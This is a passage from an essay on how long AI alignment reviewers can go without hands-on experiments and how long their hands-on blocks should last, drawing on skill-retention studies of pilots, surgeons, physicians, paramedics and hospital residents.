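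### Current and proficient

People are current if they have recently done a required amount of practice, and proficient if they can do the job to a set standard. A manager can check a logbook to see whether someone is current, but has to test them to learn whether they are proficient.

People who work often can still make errors in skills they haven't practised recently. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) describes an experiment in which Stephen Casner of NASA and colleagues tested 16 US airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots had flown an average of 623 hours in the past year and 13 in the past week. Casner's team switched off the flight management computer, which normally follows the route, so the pilots had to navigate by radio beacon, which all of them had learned to do but none had done recently. Only one made no errors. Seven misjudged the point at which a pilot who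 can't see the runway must give up the landing, and six then flew the wrong heading. Their instrument scanning and handling of the controls held up much better, although they seldom practised with all the automation off.

The pilots spent most of their 623 hours practicing other skills. Similarly, a reviewer who spent her hands-on period directing agents could return with recent experience and still not be proficient.

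Casner's team also made the instruments fail without warning, much like planting errors in a report. Almost every pilot said aloud that something was wrong, but only 81% correctly diagnosed a lagging altimeter and 56% a faulty heading indicator. Pilots who had practised diagnosing puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better than the others. The researchers suggest that this training may have covered only a few familiar failures. With 16 pilots, they could easily have missed a modest benefit, but the result is a warning for any team that plans to rely on a short course about known faults.

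### Two recency rules

A recency rule lets a person do a job only after a set amount of recent practice. To keep an active licence, the operator of a US nuclear power reactor must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter, according to the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. Those 56 or 60 hours are about 11% of a full-time job. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of supervised shift work before resuming, as Gan and Gan explain.

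The Nuclear Regulatory Commission doesn't count a shift that an operator only spends present in the control room. The operator must hold a crew post that requires a licence, carry out its duties and be responsible for them. A similar rule for alignment staff would count an experiment only if the reviewer was responsible for the result, so watching a colleague or an agent run one would not count.

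The reactor rule uses calendar quarters, so it allows longer gaps than it seems to. An operator could work seven shifts in the first week of January and the next seven in the last week of June, and stay active through a gap of about five and a half months. The airline rule prevents such long gaps by requiring a pilot to have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the 90 days before a flight.

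A pilot could complete three takeoffs and landings in a single day, and they involve little of the navigation that Casner's pilots got wrong. So the airline rule ensures little more than that a pilot has recently landed this kind of aircraft. The reactor rule covers more of the job, because an operator on shift has to deal with whatever happens. But an operator could still meet it in a quarter when nothing unusual happened. Reactor operators also have to pass an operating test every year, which checks whether they are proficient.

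Private pilots in the US can go almost two years without flying and still fly alone in good visibility. If they want to fly by instruments, the limit is six months. Werfelman traces this difference to a 1971 study that regulators used when they set the rules. In that study, pilots who had learned the hand-eye skills well still had them after four months without flying, but their ability to recall procedures, keep track of the aircraft's position and recognise abnormal situations had deteriorated significantly. Reviewers depend on recognising abnormal situations and hardly at all on hand-eye skill, so the shorter limit is more relevant to them.

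An alignment team that copied the reactor rule would ask each reviewer for seven days of experiments a quarter, or 28 a year, compared with about 65 under the nine-and-three schedule. At the pace of the experimenter described earlier, a reviewer could finish most of one experiment in seven days. The team would also be assuming that running experiments keeps reviewers qualified to judge them. Nuclear regulators never had to make a similar assumption, because reactor operators practise the same job their licence allows them to do.

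### Surgeons after a few days away

Hockenberry and Helmchen (2014), in *The Nature of Surgeon Human Capital Depreciation*, studied 188 surgeons who performed heart bypass operations on 56,315 patients in Pennsylvania between 2006 and 2010. Of these patients, 2.7% died in hospital. For each operation, the researchers counted the days since the surgeon had last operated on any inpatient. They compared each surgeon's results after longer gaps with that surgeon's own results after shorter ones, so differences in ability between surgeons can't explain what they found.

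Each extra day away was associated with a rise of about 0.07 percentage points in the death rate, or 2.5% of the average. In an interview, Helmchen put this at about 70 more deaths per 100,000 patients (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2014). The reporter pointed out that a single surgeon or hospital probably wouldn't notice. A team of twelve alignment reviewers could not detect an effect that small in its own records.

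Patient selection could produce this result if surgeons returning from a break operate first on the highest-risk patients, or hide a larger effect if surgeons who know they are out of practice start with easy cases. To limit both problems, Hockenberry and Helmchen looked separately at emergency patients, whom surgeons can't easily choose because a duty roster decides who operates. Among these patients, each day away was associated with a larger rise of 0.20 percentage points, and the rise was 0.40 points when the surgeon did at least 100 bypasses a year. Patients also didn't have more other illnesses when their surgeon had been away longer. These checks make patient selection a less likely explanation, but they don't rule out that some surgeons took time off because of illness or trouble at home and operated worse afterwards for the same reason.

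Hospital costs fell by 0.6%, or about $210, with each day a surgeon was away. Hockenberry and Helmchen had reasoned that a surgeon who had become clumsy would raise costs by taking longer and ordering more tests, while one who failed to notice a complication would spend nothing on treating it. They therefore think surgeons back from a break miss warning signs, although their data can't separate attention from dexterity or from skill at running a team. If they are right, this lapse resembles the one that worries alignment teams, where a reviewer approves a report because nothing in it strikes her as odd.

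The study covers very short gaps between operations, averaging two days and mostly within a week. Extending the trend to a nine-month absence would add about 18 percentage points to the death rate, which is not believable. An earlier study in Taiwan, by Hockenberry and two other colleagues, suggests that the effect levels off. Compared with gaps of up to two days between bypasses, gaps of 3 to 14 days raised deaths by 11% to 14%, and gaps of more than 15 days by 22%. An effect that appears after a day or two may also have more to do with being warmed up than with forgetting. In that case, a reviewer could recover by looking through some raw output before starting on her queue, and would not need a hands-on block.

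Hockenberry and Helmchen also counted the days since each surgeon's last bypass, ignoring other operations. This gap had a much smaller effect, which could have been due to chance in the full sample. Surgeons who kept doing related work, such as heart valve operations, seem to have stayed in practice for bypasses. A reviewer might likewise stay in practice at judging sycophancy experiments by running other kinds of experiments. Whether reviewing counts as related work is less clear, because the surgeons' other work was still surgery.

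### Physicians with few clinical days

Hirotaka Kato of Keio University and colleagues compared 19,170 hospitalists, physicians who specialise in treating people in hospital, by dividing them into four groups according to how many days a year they treated patients. MDedge's *Fewer inpatient work hours linked with worse patient outcomes* reports that the team examined 392,797 emergency hospital stays between 2011 and 2016, all of patients aged 65 or over in the US.

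Among physicians in the group that worked least, who averaged 58 clinical days a year, 10.5% of patients died within 30 days, compared with 9.6% in the group that worked most, who averaged 163 days. The two middle groups had death rates of 10.0% and 9.5%, so most of the difference was among physicians who worked fewer days. According to a summary by Clay Smith, working more than about 130 days a year brought no significant further improvement.

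On the nine-and-three schedule, a reviewer would do about 65 days of experiments a year, not much more than the physicians in the bottom group. There is no particular reason to think a threshold of 130 days would apply to her too, but if it did, she would have to spend half of every year on experiments. Kato's team counted total days without regard to how they were spread over the year, so a physician who worked every Monday and one who worked three months in a row could have had the same count. The study is therefore better evidence about the amount of practice than about the interval between periods of practice.

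Kato's study is also more open to selection bias than the surgeon study, because it compares different people. Kato's team acknowledge that less skilled physicians may choose part-time work, in which case working fewer days wouldn't have made them worse. Physicians also cut their clinical hours to look after children, do research or take on administration, according to Keio University's *Study Based on US Medical Big Data Finds Higher Mortality Rates* (2021), and these duties may distract them on the days they see patients. The researchers compared physicians within the same hospital and found that patients in the four groups were about equally ill, but these checks don't account for differences between the physicians themselves.

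Another possible explanation is that part-time physicians know the nurses and other staff less well, which would be a teamwork problem. Hands-on blocks could create a similar problem in an alignment reviewer's oversight work, because her queue and colleagues would change while she was away.

### Paramedics who forget and paramedics who leave

An organisation can lose experience because its staff forget or because they resign. David and Brachet (2011), in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, separated these two causes using records of ambulance calls in Mississippi. They measured the time from the alert to the patient's arrival at hospital, which averaged 36 minutes. Their main analysis covers injury calls between 2001 and 2005, and they used records going back to 1991 to count how many such calls each paramedic had previously attended.

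One study estimated that an ambulance company carries about 70% of its experience from one quarter to the next. If it took no more calls, it would have about a quarter of its experience left after a year. Departures accounted for about twice as much of the loss as forgetting did. In the study's fullest model, the company kept about 77% of the experience of current paramedics each quarter, but only 37% of the experience of those who had left.

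If people retain 77% of their experience each quarter, they lose half of it in about eight months. This doesn't mean they lose half of their skill. In the model, a paramedic's speed depends on the logarithm of experience, so losing half of a large stock of experience slows a paramedic no more than losing half of a small one. The 77% is an estimate of how much old calls help compared with recent ones, not a measurement of paramedics' performance after a long break.

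Patient selection is a smaller problem for ambulances than for hospitals. Dispatchers send whichever ambulance is close and free, so patients can't choose a good crew, and companies can't easily save difficult cases for their best people. Staff selection is more worrying, because if better paramedics stay longer and attend more calls, experience will look more useful than it is. David and Brachet's analysis of individuals guards against this by comparing each paramedic with their own earlier performance, but the figures for whole companies lack that safeguard.

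David and Brachet also found that areas where more paramedics joined or left had slower ambulances. Most of that association disappeared when they compared each area with itself over time, so something else about those areas had probably slowed the ambulances. An AI company that compared a team that rotates its reviewers with one that doesn't could similarly mistake other differences between the teams for an effect of rotation.

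### Pilots with and without recent practice

Total experience may be a poor guide to whether someone is still good at a job. Gan and Gan cite a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann in which 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a precision approach to a runway by hand. Recent flying practice was a better predictor of their performance than total flying experience or the time since flight school. If the same is true of running experiments, a senior reviewer with ten years of experience, none of it recent, could need a hands-on block more than a junior colleague who ran an experiment last month. But pilots who are good at flying by hand may choose to do more of it, which would produce the same pattern even if practice made no difference.

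*Private Pilot Flight Skill Retention 8, 16, and 24 Months Following Certification* (Childs, Spears and Prophet, 1983) describes an earlier study of private and commercial pilots that reached a similar conclusion. The rate at which they had flown since getting their licences mattered most, followed by total hours and then by years since the licence. Together, these three factors accounted for only about a quarter of the differences in performance, so a manager could not reliably predict a pilot's test results from a logbook.

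Childs and colleagues tested 42 people when they qualified as private pilots and again 8, 16 and 24 months later. All of them worked for the FAA, mostly in engineering and technical jobs. Each test covered the same manoeuvres, and an instructor marked a measure as an error if it fell outside a fixed tolerance, such as five knots of airspeed. The pilots made errors on about 9% of the measures when they qualified, 28% after 8 months, 38% after 16 months and 42% after 24 months.

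Some of the pilots took other FAA training courses during those two years, which gave the researchers an unplanned test of how long the benefit of practice lasts. The table shows how many percentage points each group's error rate rose between tests.

| Further flight training | First 8 months | 8 to 16 months | 16 to 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly before the 8-month test | 5.8 | 21.5 | 4.5 |
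| Mostly between the 8- and 16-month tests | 20.3 | 8.9 | 1.3 |
| None | 26.6 | −1.5 | Too few pilots |

The first group had about 40 hours of instrument training before the 8-month test and performed almost as well on it as when newly trained. Eight months later, its error rate had risen by more than 20 points. This is the closest example in these studies to a block of practice followed by an interval without it, and the benefit had largely disappeared within nine months. Pilots with no further training forgot most of what they lost before the first test. Nobody tested them sooner, so that loss may have taken two months or seven.

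The training did help with manoeuvres that weren't part of the instrument course. On nine of these, the first group made fewer errors at eight months than the second, and six of the differences were statistically significant. This is mildly encouraging for rotation, since a reviewer can't practise every kind of experiment in a single block.

The researchers tested the same pilots repeatedly, so selection matters less than it would in a comparison of different people. It could still have affected the result, because only 21 of the 42 pilots took the last test and extra training depended on work assignments. The −1.5 in the table is based on four people. The pilots were also beginners. Childs and colleagues note that how well someone first learned a skill may be the most important factor in keeping it, so a researcher with five years of experimental experience should keep her skills longer.

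The pilots were poor judges of their own rustiness. Their ratings of their performance on particular manoeuvres correlated only weakly with their actual error rates, at 0.36 on average. Reviewers may be no better, which is a reason not to let them decide when they need a hands-on block.

After two years, the pilots had kept almost all their skill at the engine check before takeoff, the only task for which they used a checklist, and still got 94% of the measures right. Similarly, a reviewer whose checklist includes "count the answers that have no final letter" doesn't need to remember that answers can be cut off. Checklists can't cover failures nobody has seen yet, but they take very little effort and make the rest of a reviewer's knowledge last longer.

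### A range of three to eight months

For skills that depend mainly on thinking, these sources suggest an interval of three to eight months. The three-month figure comes mostly from regulators, who may have been cautious. The eight-month figure comes from the private pilots, who had lost much of what they had learned by then, so it seems too long. The surgeons' results suggest a gap of days, but no organisation could rotate people that often, and a short warm-up may undo the effect of the gap.

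An interval of nine months is therefore hard to defend for recent hires and may be too long for anyone else. An organisation with no measurements of its own could reasonably start with six months for experienced reviewers and three or four for newer ones. It could avoid adding to the total time on experiments by shortening each hands-on period, if the shorter periods are still effective.

Research judgement might fade more slowly than flying skill. David and Brachet cite research in which people forgot how to do tasks with a fixed sequence of steps fastest, and judging an experiment has no fixed sequence. Research judgement also rests largely on broad knowledge that a reviewer uses every day, such as why an experiment needs a control. Such knowledge seems to last fairly well, since the private pilots' scores on a written test fell only from 91.5% to 82.2% in eight months. However, those scores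 didn't reliably predict how well the pilots flew. A reviewer could likewise remember what a control is for and still not notice that a report lacks one.

Other findings suggest that judgement might fade faster. In the 1971 study and in Casner's, pilots lost mental skills sooner than manual ones, even though Casner's pilots worked in the cockpit nearly every week. Researchers don't fully agree about which skills fade fastest. David and Brachet cite evidence that people lose speed sooner than accuracy, while Gan and Gan cite a review in which skills that depend on accuracy decayed faster than physical ones. If accuracy fades first, that is a problem for reviewers, because mistakes do more harm in their work than slowness does.

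Even a reviewer who forgot nothing could fall behind, because the methods change. David and Brachet point out that new technology makes existing experience obsolete. The rapid rise in Claude's share of Anthropic's research between March and August 2026 suggests that in alignment research this can happen within a single interval between hands-on periods. A reviewer who finished a hands-on period in March would have learned how experiments fail when people still assemble most of each experiment. By August she might be looking for mistakes that agents no longer make and missing new ones.

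Hands-on blocks at regular intervals can keep staff from forgetting their skills, but the methods they learned go out of date whenever the tools change, which may happen twice in one month and then not for half a year. A team could therefore set a maximum interval of six months between blocks and start the next one early whenever it adopts agents that work in a substantially different way.

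## How long a hands-on period must last

A team can schedule a reviewer's yearly experiments in one long block or in short, regular sessions. If no session lasts more than two hours, though, she may never finish an experiment.

The US armed forces faced a similar choice with pilots posted to desk jobs. For decades these pilots flew a few hours a month to stay in practice. The services later excused many of them from flying and retrained them before they returned to flying duty. Most studies of the two policies date from the 1960s and 1970s. The pilots needed their skill after the desk job, whereas reviewers need theirs while reviewing, but the studies still test fairly directly whether short, regular practice can replace full-time practice.

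### Four hours a month

The services called the monthly routine "proficiency flying." The *Aviation Career Incentive Act of 1974* (U.S. Congress, 1974) defines it as flying done under orders by officers whose current jobs would not normally keep up their flying skills.

Military aviators' minimum of four flying hours a month was a condition of flight pay, set by a 1950 executive order, according to *The Aviation Career Incentive Act of 1974*, a thesis on the law's effects (McAlear, 1978). Much the same standard had applied since 1922, long before jets, and the services set higher minimums for their own crews. Four hours a month is about 2.5% of a full-time job.

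Proficiency flying became expensive after the Korean War, when the Air Force had more flyers than flying jobs and jets burned more fuel. Starting with the 1954 budget, Congress allowed some officers to draw flight pay without flying, at first those who had served more than 20 years or held remote posts. The Air Force objected that aviators had to fly to keep up with advances in their field. In the 1971 budget, Congress extended the exemption to officers on courses of 90 days or more. The Air Force used the exemption, but the Navy kept its students flying until Congress banned proficiency flying for them a year later. The new restrictions cut the number of proficiency flyers across the services from 16,000 to about 9,000.

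The 1974 Act then replaced the monthly minimum with "gates" as the main test for continuous flight pay. An officer had to spend 6 of the first 12 years of aviation service, and 11 of the first 18, in flight training or in operational flying posts, where the work itself keeps up basic flying skills. Proficiency flying didn't count. The Navy still has gates at 12 and 18 years. According to MyNavy HR's *Monthly Flight Pay*, the 12-year gate now requires 96 months of flying, and an aviator who joins a flying post by the 15th gets credit for that month.

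The gates encourage a kind of rotation between flying and desk tours, but they control only total flying time. Under the 1974 rules, an officer could fly for six years, sit at a desk for seven, fly for another five and pass both gates. An alignment team that set only a yearly or career-long quota of experiments would also allow long gaps between them, so it would need a recency rule as well.

### What the small dose preserved

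*The Doing* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on how people keep skills, describes a 1967 study by Caines and Dainoff of 176 military pilots who flew fighters, attack aircraft or transports. Pilots who had been on proficiency flying showed more deficiencies than pilots on regular flying duty, in everything from take-off and navigation to bombing and landing. They had the most trouble when they had to take in information quickly while handling the controls. Those who had spent at least two years on proficiency flying did significantly worse than those who had started more recently.

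A few hours of flying a month didn't keep these pilots as skilled as full-time flyers, and they seem to have kept losing skill for at least two years. The hours may still have helped, because Caines and Dainoff compared them with full-time flying, not with no flying. Commanders may also have kept their best pilots in flying posts, which would exaggerate the gap.

*A Comparative Analysis of Proficiency Aviator Skill, Knowledge, and Satisfaction* (Schrady and Hanley, 1971) compared two small amounts of flying time, four and eight hours a month. The subjects were naval aviators taking courses at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, who flew an ageing jet trainer, the T-1A, to stay in practice. They usually flew four hours a month, but in 1970 the Navy let a random sample of 40 fly eight.

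That October, 37 aviators from each group took a written exam on the aircraft's systems and procedures. The eight-hour group did significantly better. In November and December, aviators flew a standard route on instruments while a colleague in the rear seat scored them. The eight-hour group's average was higher and its scores were more consistent, but the difference was not statistically significant.

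Schrady and Hanley still thought the eight-hour group was more skilful, partly because its members had been flying the extra hours for only a few months. They may be right, but the result is also consistent with the extra hours not improving their flying. The exam is weaker evidence because it tested knowledge of the aircraft's systems, and written scores didn't reliably predict flying performance among the private pilots described earlier. Every group flew, so the experiment can't show whether four hours a month was better than none.

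The aviators' answers to a questionnaire suggest why a small amount of flying might not be enough. Compulsory night and instrument flying took up most of the four hours, leaving little time for the formation flying, aerobatics and practice carrier landings they would need when they rejoined the fleet. Both groups thought four hours was too little, and one aviator called it "just a bit better than none". But the eight-hour group complained more that flying interfered with their studies.

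A reviewer with a free afternoon each month could run into the same problem. She might spend it renewing her access to the processors and getting last month's code to run again, and never reach a result she had to explain. The experience of the four-hour pilots doesn't rule out a split role with a full day of experiments every week, which would give her about eight times as much practice as they had.

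The aviators preferred short, frequent flights to a single long one every three or four weeks, because a longer gap gave them more time to forget. This makes sense for pilots, who can take off, navigate and land within an hour or two, but the experimenter described earlier had only half a result after a week.

### When the practice is too different from the job

To save money, the services also tried letting pilots practise on smaller, cheaper aircraft. *An Examination of Skill Deterioration and Retraining in the United States Navy* (Taylor and Thalman, 1977) describes an Air Force scheme to keep the pilots of large transport aircraft in practice on the T-37, a small jet trainer. It failed, partly because habits from one aircraft interfered with flying the other and partly because the pilots weren't keen on it.

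Taylor and Thalman also summarise a 1976 literature review by Prophet. It cites several studies in which pilots who had flown light aircraft during desk jobs needed more retraining when they moved to more complex aircraft than pilots who hadn't flown at all. If that is right, a little of the wrong kind of practice can be worse than none.

Using a very small language model that trains in ten minutes could make short hands-on periods workable, because a reviewer could complete a whole experiment in an afternoon. But she might get used to fixing every odd result by running the training again. With a model that takes three days to train, she would have to work out what was wrong first. The small model may also never produce the failures she has to recognise in her review queue. For example, it might never give an answer long enough to reach the length limit.

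Simplified practice works better when the job is a fixed sequence of steps. Gawron describes an experiment by Grimsley in which 60 Army trainees learned to operate a missile launch control station. Some trained on a fully working station, some on one with the power off, and some on a reproduction. All three groups remembered the procedure equally well. A reviewer could probably learn a checklist from a mock-up too, but would need realistic experiments to practise diagnosing unfamiliar faults.

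### Not flying at all, then retraining

Wright surveyed Army aviators in 1973 and concluded that excusing them from flying and then giving them refresher training would provide "better qualified aviators at less cost" than the traditional programme, as quoted by Gawron. The results also suggested that flying skill fades fastest in the first 6 to 12 months. If most of the loss happens in the first year, a second year without flying does little further harm, so the services might as well save the fuel and retrain aviators when they return to flying.

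However, Taylor and Thalman point out that Wright's performance ratings were the aviators' judgements of themselves. Pilots can be poor judges of how rusty they are. The Navy students in Monterey, who thought that four hours a month was far better than none, were also giving their opinions. Many of them enjoyed flying, which may have influenced their answers.

Wilson, also in 1973, measured performance instead. Fifteen naval aviators each made three carrier landings in a simulator. Some were current, and others had not flown for one or two years. Those away for a year did slightly worse than the current pilots, and those away for two years did no worse than those away for one. This fits Wright's idea of an early loss followed by a plateau. But if the groups were equal, each had only five people, so one unusually good or bad pilot could have changed the pattern. Wilson also tested only landing,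 which depends heavily on hand-eye skill, and pilots tend to keep that longer than mental skills.

Pilots can relearn basic flying quickly. Gawron cites a 1971 study by Seltzer and McBrayer in which commercial pilots' performance declined for about five and a half years after they qualified. They then needed only 25 minutes of ground instruction and an hour and a half in the air to regain proficiency. Private pilots needed about twice as much ground instruction and two and a half hours in the air.

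Military pilots take longer to retrain. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Air Force had too few cockpits for its new pilots, so it sent about half of them to desk jobs straight after their year of basic flight training. According to GAO's *Air Force Training* (1993), these pilots could wait up to two years and ten months before learning to fly a particular military aircraft. Before starting on that aircraft, they took a refresher course that lasted a month and a half and cost between $64,500 and $74,400 per pilot. The course took about an eighth as long as basic training and, at the lower figure, cost about an eighth as much. GAO didn't report how well the pilots flew after the course, and they still had two to eight months of further training in which to catch up.

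If an alignment researcher took two years to learn to run experiments well and needed an eighth of that time to relearn, she would need a three-month block. This estimate is very rough. These pilots were beginners who had been away for almost three years, so an experienced researcher returning after six months should need less time.

For rotation, the refresher courses suggest only that someone who was once good at a job may need weeks, not years, to recover their skills. That is not a reason to let reviewers' skills fade, because they need those skills while reviewing.

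### Relearning the old job and learning the new one

A block also has to teach reviewers what has changed while they were away, and the Army's refresher course for helicopter pilots seems to have been too short for that. *Rotary Wing Aviator Refresher Training Course (RWARTC) Evaluation* (Shivers, 1981) drew on the flight records of 36 students from ten consecutive classes, 110 student critiques and interviews with staff. The students liked the course, and Shivers judged that it was meeting its objectives very well.

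However, instructors and managers said that its graduates lacked some skills that newly trained pilots had. Many would become commanders and instructors, supervising people with skills they lacked. Students asked for more time on tactics and on flying with night vision goggles. Staff proposed a broader course but disagreed about whether it would still be a refresher or would have to qualify people in new skills. The evaluation didn't compare the two groups' flying, so the evidence for the gap is the opinion of staff who wanted more resources. The gap is still plausible, because a course designed to restore old skills need not teach new ones.

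An alignment reviewer could easily end up in the same position, having regained her old skill without knowing how the newest agents fail. Her hands-on block should therefore be longer if the tools have changed substantially, even if she was away for only three months.

People also return with different gaps. Taylor and Thalman report that a self-paced course at a Navy training centre in San Diego worked extremely well for new sonar technicians but less well for those returning from other duties. The head of curriculum didn't know where in the course to place the returning technicians and thought a performance test might help. A reviewer could take a similar test by spending the first two days of a block on an experiment with several planted faults. If she found them quickly, she could skip the exercises and start on a question of her own.

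### Practice that fits into one session

Laboratory research gives more support to small amounts of practice than the pilot studies do. Gawron describes a 1965 study by Macek, Vilter and Stubbs in which weekly rehearsal over six weeks worked better than a warm-up after two weeks. In another of Grimsley's experiments with Army trainees, those tested after four weeks and again two weeks later remembered more than those who had a single six-week gap, so even one session in the middle of an interval may help.

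Spreading out the first round of training seems to matter less. Adams and Reynolds taught Air Force recruits to follow a moving target and found no difference between practicing all at once and spreading practice over time. Fleishman and Parker used a more complex tracking task and also found no difference a week after training.

A short session just before the job can also help a lot. *Degradation of learned skills* (Sitterley, 1974) tested experienced pilots on landing a simulated spacecraft after four months without flying. Pilots who retrained with a method that used no moving display showed no significant loss of skill, and this method worked better than those with moving visual cues. Something equally simple might help a reviewer who has become used to reading summaries. Before opening her queue on Monday, she could spend the morning reading a hundred raw answers from an old experiment,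 some of them cut off or otherwise broken.

But the people in these studies could do the whole task in minutes, and they knew in advance what it would be. Reading raw output is similar enough that an hour a week might maintain the habit. Finding out why a training run went wrong takes longer and requires a run to investigate. A team could use weekly sessions for skills like reading output and blocks for skills like diagnosing runs. The sessions might also make a block's benefits last longer, though the pilot studies didn't test that combination.

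### Two weeks or two years at a trauma centre

Military surgeons have a related problem, because their own hospitals treat few severe injuries in peacetime. The US military therefore sends some of them to busy civilian trauma centres. A surgical team may go for about two weeks shortly before it deploys, while other surgeons hold posts at a civilian hospital for years.

The two arrangements suit different purposes. Two weeks is long enough for a team to rehearse working together and to get used to badly injured patients again. But the number of operations depends on who happens to arrive. If a surgeon could expect two suitable cases a week, she would do about four in two weeks and about two hundred in two years. A surgeon who leaves after two weeks may also never learn how her patients recovered. If one of them develops an infection in the fourth week, only her colleagues at the hospital will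 learn from it.

An alignment reviewer on a two-week block would have the same two problems. She would see only the faults that happened to occur, and she might leave before anyone found out whether her conclusion was right. She has an advantage over the surgeon, because a team can give her an experiment with a planted fault. The team can also send her the outcome later, although she would learn less from reading about it than from discovering it herself.

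### One full experiment and a second one

The sycophancy experiment takes about two weeks if nothing serious goes wrong. In the first week, the researcher decides on the question, tries it on the model, writes the dialogues and gets a training run to work. In the second, she counts the flips, reads the answers, finds out why the result looks odd and decides what it means. A one-week block would end just before the work most useful to a reviewer.

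She also needs time to get started. The methods and tools may have changed, she has to find a question worth asking, and she may have to wait for processors. In Narayanan's study of software engineers fixing bugs, a new part of the system slowed down recent hires but hardly affected experienced staff. Research projects are much larger than bug fixes, though, so a reviewer with no project of her own could lose more time than the experienced staff did. She could save some of it by choosing a question and arranging access before she leaves the queue.

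She could save even more time by joining an experiment that is already running, but somebody else would have designed the controls. Joining early and leaving before the end would be worse, since she would practise writing code but not interpreting the results.

Even one complete experiment doesn't give her a chance to check her explanation of the result. Suppose she finds the cut-off answers at the end of her second week and concludes that they explain most of the improvement. To find out whether she is right, she would have to raise the length limit and run the test again, perhaps adding the control that the first version lacked. If she leaves before doing this, she could go back to reviewing with more confidence even though her judgement hasn't improved.

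The table shows what blocks of different lengths might contain, assuming that an experiment takes two weeks and getting started takes one or two.

| Block | What she can do | What she misses |
|---|---|---|
| One afternoon | Read raw answers and check one suspicion | Training, debugging and drawing a conclusion |
| One week | Prepare an experiment and perhaps start it | Nearly all the interpretation |
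| Two weeks | Finish one experiment if everything is ready on the first day | Testing her explanation |
| Six weeks | Get started, finish one experiment and follow it up | Most other kinds of failure |
| Three months | Finish about five experiments, including some that fail | Little, but she is away from reviewing for longer |

Six weeks therefore looks like a sensible minimum for a reviewer who already knows how to run experiments. With the six-month interval suggested earlier for experienced staff, hands-on work would take up about 19% of her time, compared with 25% under the nine-and-three schedule. This minimum is based on how long the work takes, and nobody has tested reviewers after blocks of different lengths.

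Recent hires probably need the full three months, because they are learning the job for the first time. Research on forgetting gives another reason to let them continue after their first success. Gawron quotes Prophet's conclusion that how much people forget depends mainly on how long they go without practice, and hardly at all on how good they were beforehand. Suppose one reviewer practices for some extra weeks and leaves her hands-on block able to catch 60% of planted errors, while another leaves able to catch 45%. If each then loses 15 percentage points over several months without practice, they would end at 45% and 30%, and the first reviewer would still benefit from the extra weeks.

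The advantage may fade over time. In a 1958 study by Ammons and colleagues, people who had practised a tracking task for eight hours were no better at it two years later than people who had practised for one hour. Other researchers found that better-trained people forgot less, which would strengthen the case for a long block. The tasks in both cases were far simpler than research.

Some experiments take much longer than two weeks. If a training run lasts a month, the reviewer might spend most of a six-week block waiting, and the block could end on the day the results arrive. She could choose a smaller experiment or run two at once. Or her manager could agree to end the block when she has explained her second result, and set a latest end date so that colleagues can plan around her absence.

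AI agents may cut the time to code and run an experiment from a week to an afternoon, but the reviewer still needs time to read the answers and work out what they mean. If a team shortened its blocks in proportion to the agents' speed, it would also cut her time for interpretation, which agents speed up much less if she does it herself. It would be better to keep the six weeks and let her finish more experiments.

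## What is lost and gained when overseers change

When a reviewer leaves for a six-week block, somebody has to take over her queue of unfinished work, and six weeks later she has to take it back or start on another one. Each change is a handover, the transfer of responsibility and knowledge from one overseer to the next. A timetable shows how many reviewing hours the team gives up, but not the gaps in the next reviewer's knowledge.

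### What a reviewer carries in her head

Continuity is the knowledge of particular cases, systems and colleagues that isn't written down. When a reviewer hands over the sycophancy report, her successor also gets the agent's logs and her written comments, but not her memory of a similar experiment that failed in the spring, or her impression that this model writes longer answers after almost any extra training. He also won't know that she has never quite believed one team's flip rates, since she had no evidence and didn't want to put her doubt in writing.

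The table lists what an alignment reviewer is likely to carry. The entries are judgements, since nobody seems to have studied this.

| What she knows | Could a document carry it? | When does it go out of date? |
|---|---|---|
| Which experiments failed, and why | Mostly, because agents log nearly everything, but her successor has to think of searching | When methods change |
| A model's habits | Partly, as a list of known quirks | When the team switches models |
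| Unresolved suspicions | Only if she will write down a doubt she can't support | When somebody investigates |
| How far to trust particular colleagues and agent set-ups | Hardly at all | When people leave or the agents change |

Some of this knowledge would go out of date even if she stayed in her post. AI companies release new models several times a year, and each release makes part of what she knows about the old model's habits useless. A reviewer with two years in the job may therefore have only a few months' more experience with the current model than her successor. Suspicions stay useful longer, because they can apply to more than one model. The counting program would have treated cut-off answers as firm ones whichever model had written them, so a doubt about the program is worth passing on even after the model is replaced.

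An overseer who rotates to experiments also comes back, unlike the Mississippi paramedics who resigned and took most of their experience with them. In the meantime, she is in the same building, where her successor can consult her.

### Deaths around changeover day

Teaching hospitals are a good place to measure the harm from handovers because their doctors change on a fixed schedule and the hospitals record who dies. Residents, who are qualified doctors in specialist training, typically move to another service every two to four weeks. *Association between end-of-rotation resident transition in care and mortality* (Denson, Jensen and Saag, 2016) examined 230,701 stays at ten US veterans' hospitals between 2008 and 2014 to test whether patients did worse if their residents moved on during the stay.

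Among patients whose intern (a first-year resident) and more senior resident both changed, 4.0% died in hospital, compared with 2.1% of other patients. After Denson and colleagues adjusted for age, other illnesses, length of stay and several other factors, the odds of death were 18% higher when both changed (95% confidence interval 6% to 33%). When only the senior resident changed, the odds were 7% higher, which could be due to chance.

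Even the adjusted figures may be too high, because patients who stay longer are sicker and more likely to see a changeover. If doctors change every four weeks, a patient who stays two days has about a 7% chance of being there for a changeover, and one who stays two weeks has a 50% chance. Denson and colleagues therefore also compared patients admitted in the two days before a changeover with patients admitted on the same days two weeks later, and found no significant difference in deaths.

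An AI company could easily misread its own records in the same way. Reports that stay open for months are usually the hard ones, and they are also more likely to change reviewers, so handovers would be associated with errors even if they caused none.

In *Analysis of Resident and Attending Physician End-of-Rotation Changeover Days*, Manzoor, Sundrelingam and colleagues (2023) avoided most of this bias by classifying each patient according to a single day, the first Monday after admission (or, for one year, the first Tuesday). The residents changed on that day for about a quarter of the 95,282 patients, who were treated at four Toronto hospitals. Those patients stayed in hospital 0.2 days longer on average (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.30), but they were no more likely to die or to need intensive care in the following week. Some earlier estimates of the extra stay had been as high as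 1.6 days.

The new residents sent home slightly fewer patients on their first day, 10.9 per 100 compared with 11.6 on an ordinary Monday. Manzoor and colleagues suggest that doctors may hesitate to discharge people they don't know. A reviewer with an unfamiliar queue might hold on to reports for the same reason. The delays added up to between 327 and 504 extra bed-days a year across the four hospitals. That matters when a hospital is full, but most alignment results can wait a few days.

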